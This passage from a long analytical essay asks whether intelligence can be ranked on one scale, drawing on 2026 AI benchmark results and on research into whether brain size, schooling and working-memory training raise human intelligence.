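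Crane's conclusion about superintelligence doesn't follow, though he may be right about the word. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. We can check whether an intellect meets this definition one domain at a time, without a scale that covers them all. Evaluative words allow comparisons of this kind. A cook who makes better soup, bread and fish than another, and is at least as good at everything else, is the better cook, even though cooking skill has no unit of measurement.

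### LeCun and Hassabis on generality

In December 2025 LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to people. For example, he said people play chess badly compared with machines because they can't keep enough possible sequences of moves in memory. He added that robots still can't do what any cat can, even though computers learned to do calculus decades ago.

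Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but he called brains "extremely general" and said that they, like the large models behind current AI, are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He also said it was amazing that people invented chess at all, given that their brains evolved for hunting and gathering.

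Hassabis's distinction answers LeCun's chess example, because people can be general without being the best at everything. The comparison with Turing machines is less helpful. An old laptop could also run any program with enough time and memory, so this kind of generality doesn't separate clever systems from useless ones. Kelly made a similar objection in 2017, pointing out that real minds have limited time and storage.

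The two men disagree mainly about how broad a mind must be to count as general, and less about human abilities. Their exchange doesn't settle whether there is a common scale, because a system can have a very wide range of abilities even if no single number describes them all.

### Two readings of the same results

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) explains why new results rarely settle such disputes. It uses "realists" for people who believe that intelligence is a single universal process, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. Many researchers hold a mixture of these views, often without saying so.

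One example is scaling. As developers train larger networks on more text, prediction errors fall along smooth curves and scores on many tasks rise. In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues took GPT-4's success in many fields as a sign of an early general intelligence. The computer scientist Mitchell, who interprets this progress as a pluralist would, quotes an engineer's joke that such claims are like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Pluralists think large collections of text contain patterns useful for many tasks, which a model can learn without acquiring any general ability.

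Oldenburg and colleagues find the same disagreement about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Realists see a new ability emerging, while pluralists suspect that the scoring creates the jump. Suppose a benchmark consists of ten-step calculations and gives credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve about 0.1 percent of the problems, rising to about 3 percent at 70 percent accuracy per step and about 35 percent at 90 percent. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score. In this case, researchers can settle the question by marking each step separately.

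Failures have also turned out to be better evidence than the disagreement between realists and pluralists suggests. Realists thought more training or better engineering would fix weaknesses in planning and reasoning, while pluralists often saw them as signs of fundamental limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this 2026 model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who expected models to remain weak at such tasks was wrong. But these scores don't establish realism, because one model could have learned many separate skills.

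The strictest pluralists say that comparisons between different kinds of mind make no sense. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. A realist says that ants and people have different ways of solving the same problem, finding a route. A strict pluralist says the problems themselves differ, because an ant has an ant's body and lives in an ant's world. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if strict pluralists count every species that copes with its own surroundings as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest asking more specific questions, such as how dangerous one agent is to others, which people can answer about a machine without first deciding how intelligent it is.

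### Superiority without a scale

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies the pluralist argument by applying it to size. The paper, dated 1 April, gives seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a person. One is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, since it could refer to height, volume, weight or the logarithm of girth times the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures, so any future machine will surely be larger than people on some and smaller on others. According to a footnote, lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". Another proof is that a machine and a person together will always be larger than the machine alone.

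The joke works because a cargo ship is larger than a person in length, width, height and weight, so nobody needs to choose between the measures. A ladder may be taller than a person but lighter, so whether it is larger depends on the measure. The parody shows that there can be a clear winner even when there are many measures, but it doesn't show that AI will be like the ship. There is some reason to doubt that it will, because a solid object that is much longer and wider than another is nearly always heavier too, while mental abilities have no such geometrical link.

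One system dominates another if it scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. Their profiles cross if each leads on some ability, and the ranking can then depend on how the abilities are weighted. Suppose system A scores 9 on one ability and 6 on another, while system B scores 5 on both. A dominates B. If the abilities have weights u and v, A's total is larger by 4u + v, which is positive for any positive weights. The same holds for any number of abilities, because the difference between the totals is the weighted sum of A's leads, none of which is negative. People who disagree about which abilities matter most will therefore still agree that A ranks higher.

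Suppose A's second score is 2, so the profiles are (9, 2) and (5, 5). A's lead in the total is then 4u − 3v. With equal weights, A wins 11 to 10. If the second ability counts double, A loses 13 to 15. A falls behind once the second ability counts more than four thirds as much as the first. Whenever two profiles cross, positive weights can put either system ahead by giving nearly all the weight to an ability on which it leads.

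Dominance also avoids the problem of units. Replacing every score on the first ability with its square root keeps the scores in the same order, so a system that dominated before still dominates. For the crossing pair, A's 9 becomes 3 and B's 5 becomes about 2.2. With equal weights, A now loses 5 to 7.2, although neither system has changed.

However, dominance becomes rarer as the list of abilities grows. If two systems were equally likely to lead on each ability, and the abilities were unrelated, one would dominate the other half the time with two abilities but only once in 512 times with ten.

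When abilities are correlated, it is more common for one mind to be better than another at all of them. In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander calls concepts like intelligence bundles of useful correlations. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting, boxing, wrestling and gripping. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since one might box better and the other lift more. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematics sections of the SAT, an American university entrance test. If the scores follow the normal curve, one student will beat the other on both sections in about 76 percent of random pairs, compared with 50 percent if the sections were unrelated.

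Alexander extends this to machines. The "bitter lesson" of his title is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that adding computing power and training data has worked better than building in human knowledge of each subject. Larger models improve at many tasks together, so GPT-4 beats GPT-2 much as Einstein beats a toddler. This is convincing for successive models of the same kind, but less so for a language model and the software that drives a car, which have different inputs, outputs and training. The SAT correlation comes from people, nearly all of whom have sight, language and long-term memory, so it gives no reason to expect a similar correlation among machines with different designs.

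### People and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares respond to the pluralists in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, they answer no and cite Davis. They then return to the chimpanzee comparison that MIRI had used against Chollet. They argue that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet people are far ahead of chimpanzees, and machines with limitations of their own could still get similarly far ahead of people.

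Alexander notes that people aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way, so they don't strictly dominate them, and the comparison depends on something weaker than dominance. Suppose one system scores 90 on three abilities and 4 on a fourth, and another scores 10 on the first three and 5 on the fourth. Neither dominates the other, but the second ranks higher overall only if the fourth ability counts more than 240 times as much as each of the others. Almost nobody would accept that weighting, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel are wrong to say that an equally plausible set of choices will always give a very different result.

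Which weights are reasonable still depends on the purpose. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* focuses on the power to reshape the world. People can irrigate deserts and wipe out diseases, and chimpanzees survive because people let them. It hardly matters for this purpose if a chimpanzee beats people at a particular mental task.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that machines can't be dangerous because intelligence has no scale. But it replaces the question of which mind is more intelligent with the question of which would win a conflict, and winning also depends on numbers, resources and who controls the machines. The gap between people and chimpanzees shows that an uneven mind can gain a decisive advantage, but it is a single case. Davis's elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but nothing like the power over it that people have over chimpanzees.

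### The uneven abilities of AI in late 2026

AI systems have now proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers have long been better than any person at chess and arithmetic. On these activities alone, machines outperform everyone. They outperform an average adult at many more, including recalling facts, translating between many languages and writing programs. Discussions of "human level" often confuse outperforming an average person at everything with outperforming the best human expert in every field, which is harder.

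The profiles still cross when the list includes physical skill. Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote in February 2026 that AI systems struggle with manual dexterity and with reliably interpreting everyday scenes. Someone could remove dexterity from the list because it isn't purely mental. The machine's profile might then dominate, but its dexterity would not have improved.

Recognising the limits of one's own knowledge is another uneven ability. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions about business, law, health, science and other subjects, and allows them to decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it must have answered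 about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore more than half, or about 12 of the 21 percent it didn't get right. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have hallucination rates of only 4 percent.

The rate is informative only alongside accuracy, because a model can have a low rate without being capable. The tiny LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent. In a September version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1 percent, for another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. If the rate counts as a separate ability, no model that ever gets an answer wrong can dominate that program.

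Artificial Analysis has to choose weights to combine the two in its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10 percent of the index to accuracy on this test and 5 percent to avoiding hallucination. At these weights, the Gemini models' lead of about 53 points over Fable 5.2 in avoiding hallucination would offset a deficit of about 26 points in accuracy. With equal weights, it would offset a deficit of about 53 points. The test results don't determine which weighting is right. A lawyer who has to check every citation may care more about wrong answers than a novelist looking for ideas does.

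Even a new model may not be better at everything than the one it replaces. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 percent, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of long office projects, Astra's analysis was better than Sol's but its presentation was worse. Leading models from different companies also have different strengths. Artificial Analysis reported that Astra passed 33.2 percent of the tasks on a test of reasoning about professional documents, while Claude Fable 5.1 passed 26.2 percent, but Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the factual questions.

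Companies can also measure an ability very differently under the same name. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement first gave hallucination rates of 4.2 percent for Astra and 12.2 percent for Sol, then changed them to 2 and 9.4 percent later that day. Artificial Analysis found much higher rates, 51 percent for Astra and 92 percent for Sol. Both sources rank Astra ahead of Sol, which is all a claim of dominance needs, but how many times better Astra is depends on whose measure one uses.

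Artificial Analysis doesn't report a human score, and people guess too, so these results don't show that people are better than AI at admitting ignorance. They do show that pluralists are right about today's leading models. Each model is ahead of its rivals on some abilities and behind on others, so which one comes first depends partly on how much weight each ability gets. Pluralists conclude that researchers should test each important ability separately and shouldn't infer one from another. Kelly's prediction that no single system will do everything better than people also still holds, at least if physical tasks are included.

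Their critics expect the remaining human advantages to disappear. AGI Friday defines artificial general intelligence as the point when people can no longer identify ways in which AI is less capable than they are. It may be impossible to say exactly when this happens, just as nobody can name the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped develop this argument, disagrees about the end point. He thinks even very capable systems will keep some weaknesses that look absurd to people, and will learn to work around them, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room. He doesn't think this makes AI safe, but he expects the danger to look stranger than in stories where a machine smoothly solves every problem.

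## Whether a larger brain causes higher intelligence

If intelligence can be raised as a single quantity, brain size is the clearest candidate for what to raise. A scanner can measure it in physical units, and a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. The amount of brain tissue might be the common cause behind g, but increasing it could also be useful if g has no single cause. In either case, enlarging a brain would have to raise ability in general, and a correlation between size and test scores is some evidence that it would, but not enough to establish it.

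### How strong the correlation is

Early researchers measured heads from the outside or weighed brains after death. The first study to use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), in 1991, scanned 40 students and found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and intelligence. Later meta-analyses, which pooled the results of many studies, found weaker correlations of 0.33 in 2005 and 0.24 in 2015, the latter by the psychologist Jakob Pietschnig and others. Nave, Jung and colleagues point out in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2019) that the published results in the 2015 analysis averaged 0.30 and the unpublished ones only 0.17. Researchers were evidently more likely to publish strong correlations than weak ones.

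Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, updated the analysis with 194 samples and more than 26,000 people. They tried 432 reasonable ways of choosing and combining studies, because earlier teams had made these choices differently and reached different answers. The correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, but three quarters of the estimates were no higher than 0.26. Their best estimate for healthy people was again 0.24. The correlation was 0.31 in studies whose tests were the best measures of g, compared with 0.19 in studies whose tests were only good measures.

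Nave and colleagues avoided the problem of selective publication by registering their analysis plan in advance. They used brain scans of 13,608 adults over 40 from UK Biobank and scores on a two-minute test of 13 reasoning questions. After they controlled for sex, age, height and ancestry, the correlation between brain size and test score was 0.19. Scores on such a short test are noisy, which weakens any correlation, and correcting for this raised the figure to as much as 0.25. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* extracted a general factor from four tests in the same database. Its estimate for total brain volume was 0.276, as reported by Genç, Metzen and colleagues (2023) in *Structural architecture and brain network efficiency link polygenic scores to intelligence*. So the true correlation is probably between 0.2 and 0.3.

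A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in IQ. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score 3.6 points higher on average (0.24 × 15). If you picked two people at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher IQ about 58 percent of the time. Knowing a stranger's brain volume would reduce the typical error in guessing their IQ from 15 points to 14.6.

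In the UK Biobank results, an extra 100 cm³ of brain volume was associated with reasoning scores 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about 2 points on an IQ scale. One standard deviation of brain volume was about 140 cm³. Taller people and men tend to have larger brains, and once the researchers had accounted for height, sex and the other controls, volume explained only another 2.1 percent of the variation in scores.

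The association may be stronger for some abilities than for others. Pietschnig and colleagues found similar correlations for verbal and nonverbal IQ, at 0.19 and 0.21 in healthy people. But in UK Biobank, volume correlated 0.19 with reasoning, 0.11 with memory for numbers, 0.05 with visual memory and 0.02 with reaction speed. If volume acted purely through the general factor, these correlations should be proportional to the tests' loadings on that factor. The loading was 0.78 for reasoning and 0.37 for reaction time, so the correlation with reaction speed should be about 0.09. Nave and colleagues attributed the weak results for memory to poor tests, but a poor test also has a lower loading, so this doesn't fully explain the shortfall. With only four tests the loadings are rough, but the pattern looks more like an effect on reasoning than an equal effect on all abilities.

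### Comparing brothers and sisters

People with larger brains could score higher for reasons other than brain size. Children who eat well and are rarely ill may grow larger brains and also learn more at school. Causation could also run the other way, since learning changes the brain. Goriounova and Mansvelder (2019), in *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, mention that people who learn to juggle show temporary changes in the brain areas that process complex visual motion. Statistical controls can account only for what researchers have measured, and UK Biobank did not record everything about its participants' childhoods.

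Comparing siblings controls for whatever they share, including their parents' income, their neighbourhood and most of their home life. If the sibling with the larger brain also tends to be the more intelligent one, marriage patterns can't explain it either. If intelligent people tended to marry people with large brains, their descendants would inherit genes for both, and the traits would correlate across the population even if neither affected the other. But each parent passes on one of two copies of every gene at random, so a child who gets the copy for a larger brain is no more likely than a sibling to get an unrelated gene for higher intelligence.

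*Brain Size Does Not Predict General Cognitive Ability within Families* (Schoenemann et al., 2000) compared 36 pairs of sisters and found essentially no correlation between their differences in brain size and their differences in general ability. For years this was the best evidence that the association between brain size and intelligence came from family background.

The study was too small to support that conclusion. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with 1,022 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study, and found a correlation within families of 0.18 after correcting for measurement error. In a further 2,698 people from Minnesota, they found a correlation of 0.19 using head circumference instead of brain volume. If the true correlation is 0.18, the earlier study, with only 36 pairs, had less than a one in five chance of detecting it.

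The correlation is somewhat lower within families than among unrelated people, which suggests that family background accounts for a small part of the association. Sibling comparisons don't rule out causes that differ between siblings, such as a difficult birth or a serious illness. They also can't show whether brain size affects intelligence, intelligence affects brain size, or one gene affects both separately.

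### Genes for brain size and genes for intelligence

Genetic studies can address the direction of causation, because learning doesn't change a person's DNA. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2020) compared genetic variants associated with brain volume in 47,316 people with results from an existing study of intelligence in 269,867 people. The genetic correlation was 0.24. The two traits shared 92 genes, mostly involved in regulating cell growth.

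The genetic overlap between brain volume and intelligence makes it unlikely that nutrition or schooling produces the whole association between them. But the genetic correlation is only 0.24, so the genetic influences on brain volume account for about 6 percent of the genetic variance in intelligence. Different mental tests typically have genetic correlations with one another above 0.6, so total brain volume can't be the main thing they have in common.

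Lee and Morris (2025) use the same data to argue that the association is probably causal. If larger brains make people more intelligent, every variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence, at least slightly. But a variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because it could work in some other way, such as by improving the connections between nerve cells. Jansen and colleagues had found this pattern. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume affected intelligence in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 17 million times. Of the 243 variants most clearly linked to intelligence, only 151, or 62 percent, affected brain volume in the same direction.

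The perfect agreement of the 24 is impressive, but the contrast with the 62 percent is less so. The study of intelligence was almost six times as large as the study of brain volume, so it gave a much more reliable estimate of a small effect's direction. Some of the 92 variants that seemed to disagree may have had effects on brain volume too small for the smaller study to measure. Lee and Morris acknowledge that the agreement weakens when larger studies add more variants for brain size. They suggest that overall volume may be a good stand-in for the real cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions.

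Studies that start from the genetics of intelligence support this suggestion. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, and people with higher scores for intelligence or education do somewhat better on mental tests. Researchers can then test whether a particular feature of the brain explains part of this link. Genç and colleagues describe an earlier study that found no clear overall role for total brain volume. In their own sample of 523 adults, mostly university students, the surface area of particular regions and the efficiency of the brain's fibre network accounted for part of the link. These regions lay partly in the frontal and parietal lobes, towards the front and upper back of the brain.

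### Mendelian randomisation

Mendelian randomisation treats inheritance as a natural experiment. Because chance decides which copy of a gene a child gets from each parent, people with a variant for a larger head resemble people randomly assigned larger heads in a trial. Dividing the variant's effect on intelligence by its effect on head size estimates how much head size affects intelligence.

*Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* (Qian, Gao and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to ten variants associated with infant head circumference. The table shows the calculation for five of them, with effects in standard deviations per copy of the variant that enlarges the head.

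| Nearest gene | Effect on head circumference | Effect on intelligence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMGA2 | 0.071 | 0.009 | 0.13 |
| SBNO1 | 0.091 | 0.016 | 0.18 |
| DDX27 | 0.078 | 0.021 | 0.27 |
| ZNF423 | 0.066 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| LOC107985825 | 0.293 | −0.001 | 0.00 |

Combining all ten gave an effect of 0.14 standard deviations of intelligence, or about 2 IQ points, for each standard deviation of head circumference. Variants for birth length had no clear effect on intelligence, and variants for birth weight had an effect too small to pass the study's threshold. The result is therefore less likely to reflect only healthy growth of the whole body.

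The method depends on three assumptions:

- The variants really affect head size.
- They are unrelated to anything else that influences both head size and intelligence.
- They affect intelligence only through head size.

Only two of the ten variants, those near HMGA2 and SBNO1, meet the usual statistical standard for the first assumption. Qian and colleagues relaxed the standard to include the others, so some of the links with head size may be due to chance. That could be why the variant with by far the largest apparent effect on head size has no effect on intelligence.

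The other two assumptions are harder to check. The HMGA2 variant is well known to affect height, and intelligent people tend to marry taller people, so genes for height can become associated with intelligence without affecting it. Comparisons within families would remove this problem, but the study used results from the general population. According to Lee and Morris, a polygenic score predicts intelligence about 80 percent as well when researchers hold the parents' scores constant. Such biases therefore don't account for most of what these scores predict, although they could matter more for ten particular variants.

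A gene that helps nerve cells grow might both enlarge the head and improve the connections between cells, and any gain in intelligence could come entirely from the connections. MR-Egger, a method designed to allow for such side effects, found no significant effect of head size. Qian and colleagues set this result aside, arguing that the method fails when all the variants have effects in the same direction. A simpler explanation is that ten variants are too few for the method to detect much. But that makes the check uninformative, so side effects remain possible.

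Jansen and colleagues ran the analysis for brain volume in both directions. An increase of one standard deviation in volume raised intelligence by 0.154 standard deviations, and an increase of one standard deviation in intelligence raised volume by 0.139. Intelligent people may do things that enlarge their brains, but effects of nearly equal size in both directions would also be expected if many genes influence growth in ways that affect both traits. Jansen and colleagues caution that their results hold only if the assumptions of the analysis are true.

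The sibling and genetic studies have different weaknesses, but both estimate the effect of a standard deviation of brain or head size at between 2 and 3 IQ points. Something closely tied to brain size therefore probably raises intelligence a little, although none of these studies shows that volume itself does.

### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Researchers can't ethically enlarge people's brains in an experiment, but they have bred fish for larger ones. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs and Benefits of Evolving a Larger Brain*, Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred some lines of guppies for large brains relative to their bodies and others for small ones. After only two generations, relative brain size differed by about 9 percent between the two groups.

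The researchers then trained the fish to find food by telling apart displays with different numbers of symbols. Females from the large-brained lines did better than those from the small-brained lines, but there was no clear difference among males. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced fewer offspring. The evolutionary optimality challenge predicts this kind of trade-off.

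The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe soon questioned whether the experiment showed better cognition, and Kotrschal and colleagues defended their interpretation. The doubts are reasonable, since the advantage appeared in one sex on one task, and a fish can do better on a food task because it is hungrier, bolder or less frightened of the tank. A single task also can't show that general ability improved.

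Even so, the experiment is valuable because the researchers chose which fish would breed, so family wealth and schooling can't explain the result. But the genes that enlarge the brain may have other effects, and selection changes those too. Marhounová and colleagues (2019) later counted the neurons in fish from the same lines (*Artificial Selection for Brain Size Leads to Matching Changes in Overall Number of Neurons*). The larger brains had correspondingly more neurons, so the breeding experiment doesn't separate the effect of volume from the effect of having more cells.

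### Brains of other species

Across species, brain volume alone is a poor guide to intelligence. Elephants and whales have much larger brains than people. Total neuron count doesn't rank people first either. In *The Elephant Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, about three times the human number. Almost all of these were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer layer most involved in reasoning, had only 5.6 billion.

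People have many more neurons in the cortex than elephants do, but not more than every animal. Goriounova and Mansvelder report that the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons and the human cortex 19 to 23 billion. If the number of cortical neurons determined intelligence, pilot whales should be far more intelligent than people. Perhaps they are better at some things that matter in the sea, but nothing known about them suggests a large general advantage.

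Nave and colleagues cite a study in which ravens and crows matched great apes at holding back an impulsive movement, despite having much smaller brains. But they also cite studies in which species with larger brains did better on particular tests of self-control or problem solving.

Brain size explains intelligence better among animals with similar brains. Goriounova and Mansvelder describe the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. They go too far in concluding that human intelligence must be explained by cells and their genes and not by gross anatomy. If the human brain is organised like a monkey's but is much larger, its size is an obvious candidate for explaining part of the difference in intelligence. The whale and the elephant show only that size doesn't make up for every difference in organisation. Comparing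 humans with monkeys also can't isolate the effect of size, because so much else changed as the human brain grew.

### The average difference between men and women

Men's brains are larger than women's on average, and critics of the link between brain size and intelligence often ask why men don't score much higher. In the UK Biobank data, sex correlated 0.62 with brain volume, which in a sample of about half men and half women means a gap of about 1.24 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of volume goes with 0.19 standard deviations of reasoning, men should score about 3.5 IQ points higher. Nave and colleagues describe the sex differences on all their cognitive tests as "meager".

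Yet the association between brain volume and reasoning was nearly the same in women (0.16) and men (0.15). So volume can still make a difference among people whose brains are otherwise similar. Nave and colleagues suggest that other features make up for women's smaller average volume, and mention a study of 5,216 people that found a thicker cortex in women. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the thicker cortex compensates for the smaller volume.

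The objection therefore refutes the idea that a given brain volume always provides a given amount of intelligence, but not the idea that size has a causal effect when everything else stays the same. It still weakens the case for trying to raise intelligence by increasing brain size, because it shows that brains can differ by more than 150 cm³ on average with little difference in ability.

### How much a larger brain could add

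If the effect were entirely causal, a treatment that enlarged a person's brain by 140 cm³, roughly a tenth of its volume, would be expected to raise IQ by 2 to 3 points. A 15-point gain would require the brain to grow by five to seven and a half standard deviations, or at least 700 cm³, which is far outside the normal range. Even this calculation probably overstates the gain, because Nave and colleagues found that the association seemed to weaken or disappear among people with the very smallest and largest brains.

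Some ways of enlarging a brain are harmful. Jansen and colleagues found that 89 of the 343 genes they had linked to brain volume can also cause inherited disorders, often with abnormal brain development. Mutations in PTEN and AKT3, for example, can produce an abnormally large head or brain, and people with these conditions often have intellectual disabilities. Extra tissue doesn't help if its cells grow in the wrong places or connect badly.

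The timing of cortical growth also matters. Goriounova and Mansvelder describe research in which children with higher IQs had a longer period of cortical growth, followed by equally vigorous thinning in adolescence. The thinning probably reflects the removal of connections the brain doesn't need. Around age 12, the correlation between intelligence and the amount of grey matter (the tissue that contains most of the neurons' cell bodies) turns negative. A drug that kept the cortex growing through adolescence could therefore increase its volume but lower the child's ability.

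A larger brain appears to raise human intelligence slightly, and only when other things change with it. The extra volume would have to contain more working neurons, with connections that form and disappear at the right ages, and the body would have to supply the energy those neurons use. Natural selection adjusted these things together over many generations, but a treatment would have to do so in one lifetime, starting before birth or in early childhood, when the brain does most of its growing.

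## What happens when people try to raise general intelligence

Nobody can yet enlarge a healthy person's brain, so attempts to raise intelligence have relied on teaching, practice and better food, and more recently on choosing among embryos. Several of these have raised test scores, but a score can rise without a general gain. In the four-test example, drilling raised the vocabulary score by two standard deviations and the total by about nine and a half IQ points, without improving anything else. If g rose by 0.71 standard deviations instead, every test score would rise by half a standard deviation, and the total would rise by the same nine and a half points.

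| | Gain from drilling vocabulary | Gain from a rise in g |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 30 points | 7.5 points |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 7.5 points |
| Memory for digits | 0 | 7.5 points |
| Rotating shapes | 0 | 7.5 points |
| Total | 9.5 points | 9.5 points |
| A fifth, similar test that nobody practised | 0 | 7.5 points |

Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from the total, so they look at the separate tests. One method, Jensen's, compares the gain on each test with that test's loading on g. Another is to look for transfer, meaning improvement on tasks the person did not practise. Psychologists call transfer near when the new task resembles the practised one and far when it does not.

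A stricter check is measurement invariance. A set of tests is invariant between two groups if people with the same underlying abilities have the same expected score on every test, whichever group they belong to. Drilling violates this condition because two people with the same g can differ by 30 points in vocabulary. Researchers test for invariance by fitting one factor model to both groups and checking whether differences in the factors account for all the differences in average scores. A change in g could not produce the gains from drilling, because the four tests have equal loadings and an increase in g would raise all four scores equally.

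### Schooling

Children with higher scores tend to stay in education longer, so if we simply compared graduates with early leavers, we would credit schools with differences that already existed. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that dealt with this problem in one of three ways.

| Comparison | Gain per extra year of education |
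|---|---|
| People with the same score on an earlier test but different amounts of education | 1.2 IQ points |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in compulsory schooling | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

Changes in compulsory schooling provide the best evidence, because pupils did not choose them. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, with districts making the change at different times. Men from districts that had already made the change scored higher on the army's intelligence test at about 19, and the researchers estimated the gain at 3.7 points per year of school. Strictly, such estimates apply only to pupils who would otherwise have left as early as the law allowed.

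The 5.2-point figure is less secure. It comes from children aged about 10 on average, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this kind that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. The gain was also larger on tests of reading, arithmetic and other school subjects (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points), so some of it probably came from direct teaching of the tested material.

*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) examines a different weakness in the smallest estimate. No test measures ability perfectly, so two people with the same early score may differ in ability. Suppose future university students average 110 at age 11, everyone else averages 95, and measurement error makes up a fifth of the variance within each group. Among children who score 105, the future students have probably had slightly bad luck and the others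 slightly good luck, so their true scores would average 106 and 103. On a later test the students would lead by three points, or one point for each year of a three-year degree, even if university had no effect. An error of this size would account for most of the 1.2 points.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't determine whether the gains were general, because most of the studies analysed separate tests without estimating g. But the gains did extend beyond taught facts. Where governments had changed compulsory schooling, scores on reasoning, memory and speed tests rose by 2.3 points per extra year of schooling. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) also found that schooling raised working memory and fluid intelligence, as well as crystallized knowledge, in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11.

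Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tested whether education raises g in 1,091 people from the Edinburgh area. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and all took up to ten tests at about 70. The researchers compared three models, each adjusted for the score at 11. In the first, education raised g, which raised all ten test scores. In the second, education raised g and also affected particular tests directly. In the third, education affected particular tests but not g.

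The last model fitted best. Education was linked to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering a story, but not to the other three, which tested holding numbers, letters or positions in mind. An earlier study of the same people had found no link between education and reaction time. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Spearman had expected this in 1927, writing that education strongly influences specific abilities but normally has little influence on g.

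The evidence against a general gain is weaker than it seems. The three models fit almost equally well on several standard measures, and the preferred one scored best on a measure that balances accuracy against complexity. Almost sixty years had passed since the first test, so a general gain could have faded. Judd and colleagues found an effect on working memory in children, which suggests that age matters. An improvement on seven varied tests out of ten is also broad by everyday standards, whether or not it comes from g.

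The mutualism model predicts an uneven result of this kind, with large gains in the abilities that schools exercise and small ones elsewhere. The review *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests one way this could happen. Knowledge may help with memory and reasoning by giving people better strategies.

### Working-memory training

People who are good at holding information in mind while using it tend to reason well, so many psychologists hoped that training this ability, called working memory, would improve reasoning. In a typical exercise, the n-back task, a person watches a series of items and says whether each one matches the item shown two or three steps earlier. The exercise gets harder as the person improves.

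*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis of 87 studies of working-memory training. Compared with people who did another activity, trained people improved by about 0.8 standard deviations (12 points on an IQ-like scale) on the practised tasks or very similar ones. They improved by about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, and by less than 0.1 on tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic. If working memory and reasoning correlate 0.5, as the tests in the invented example do, people whose working memory is naturally 0.8 standard deviations better will, on average, be about 0.4 better at reasoning. Training improved performance on the practised tasks by 0.8 without producing that gain in reasoning.

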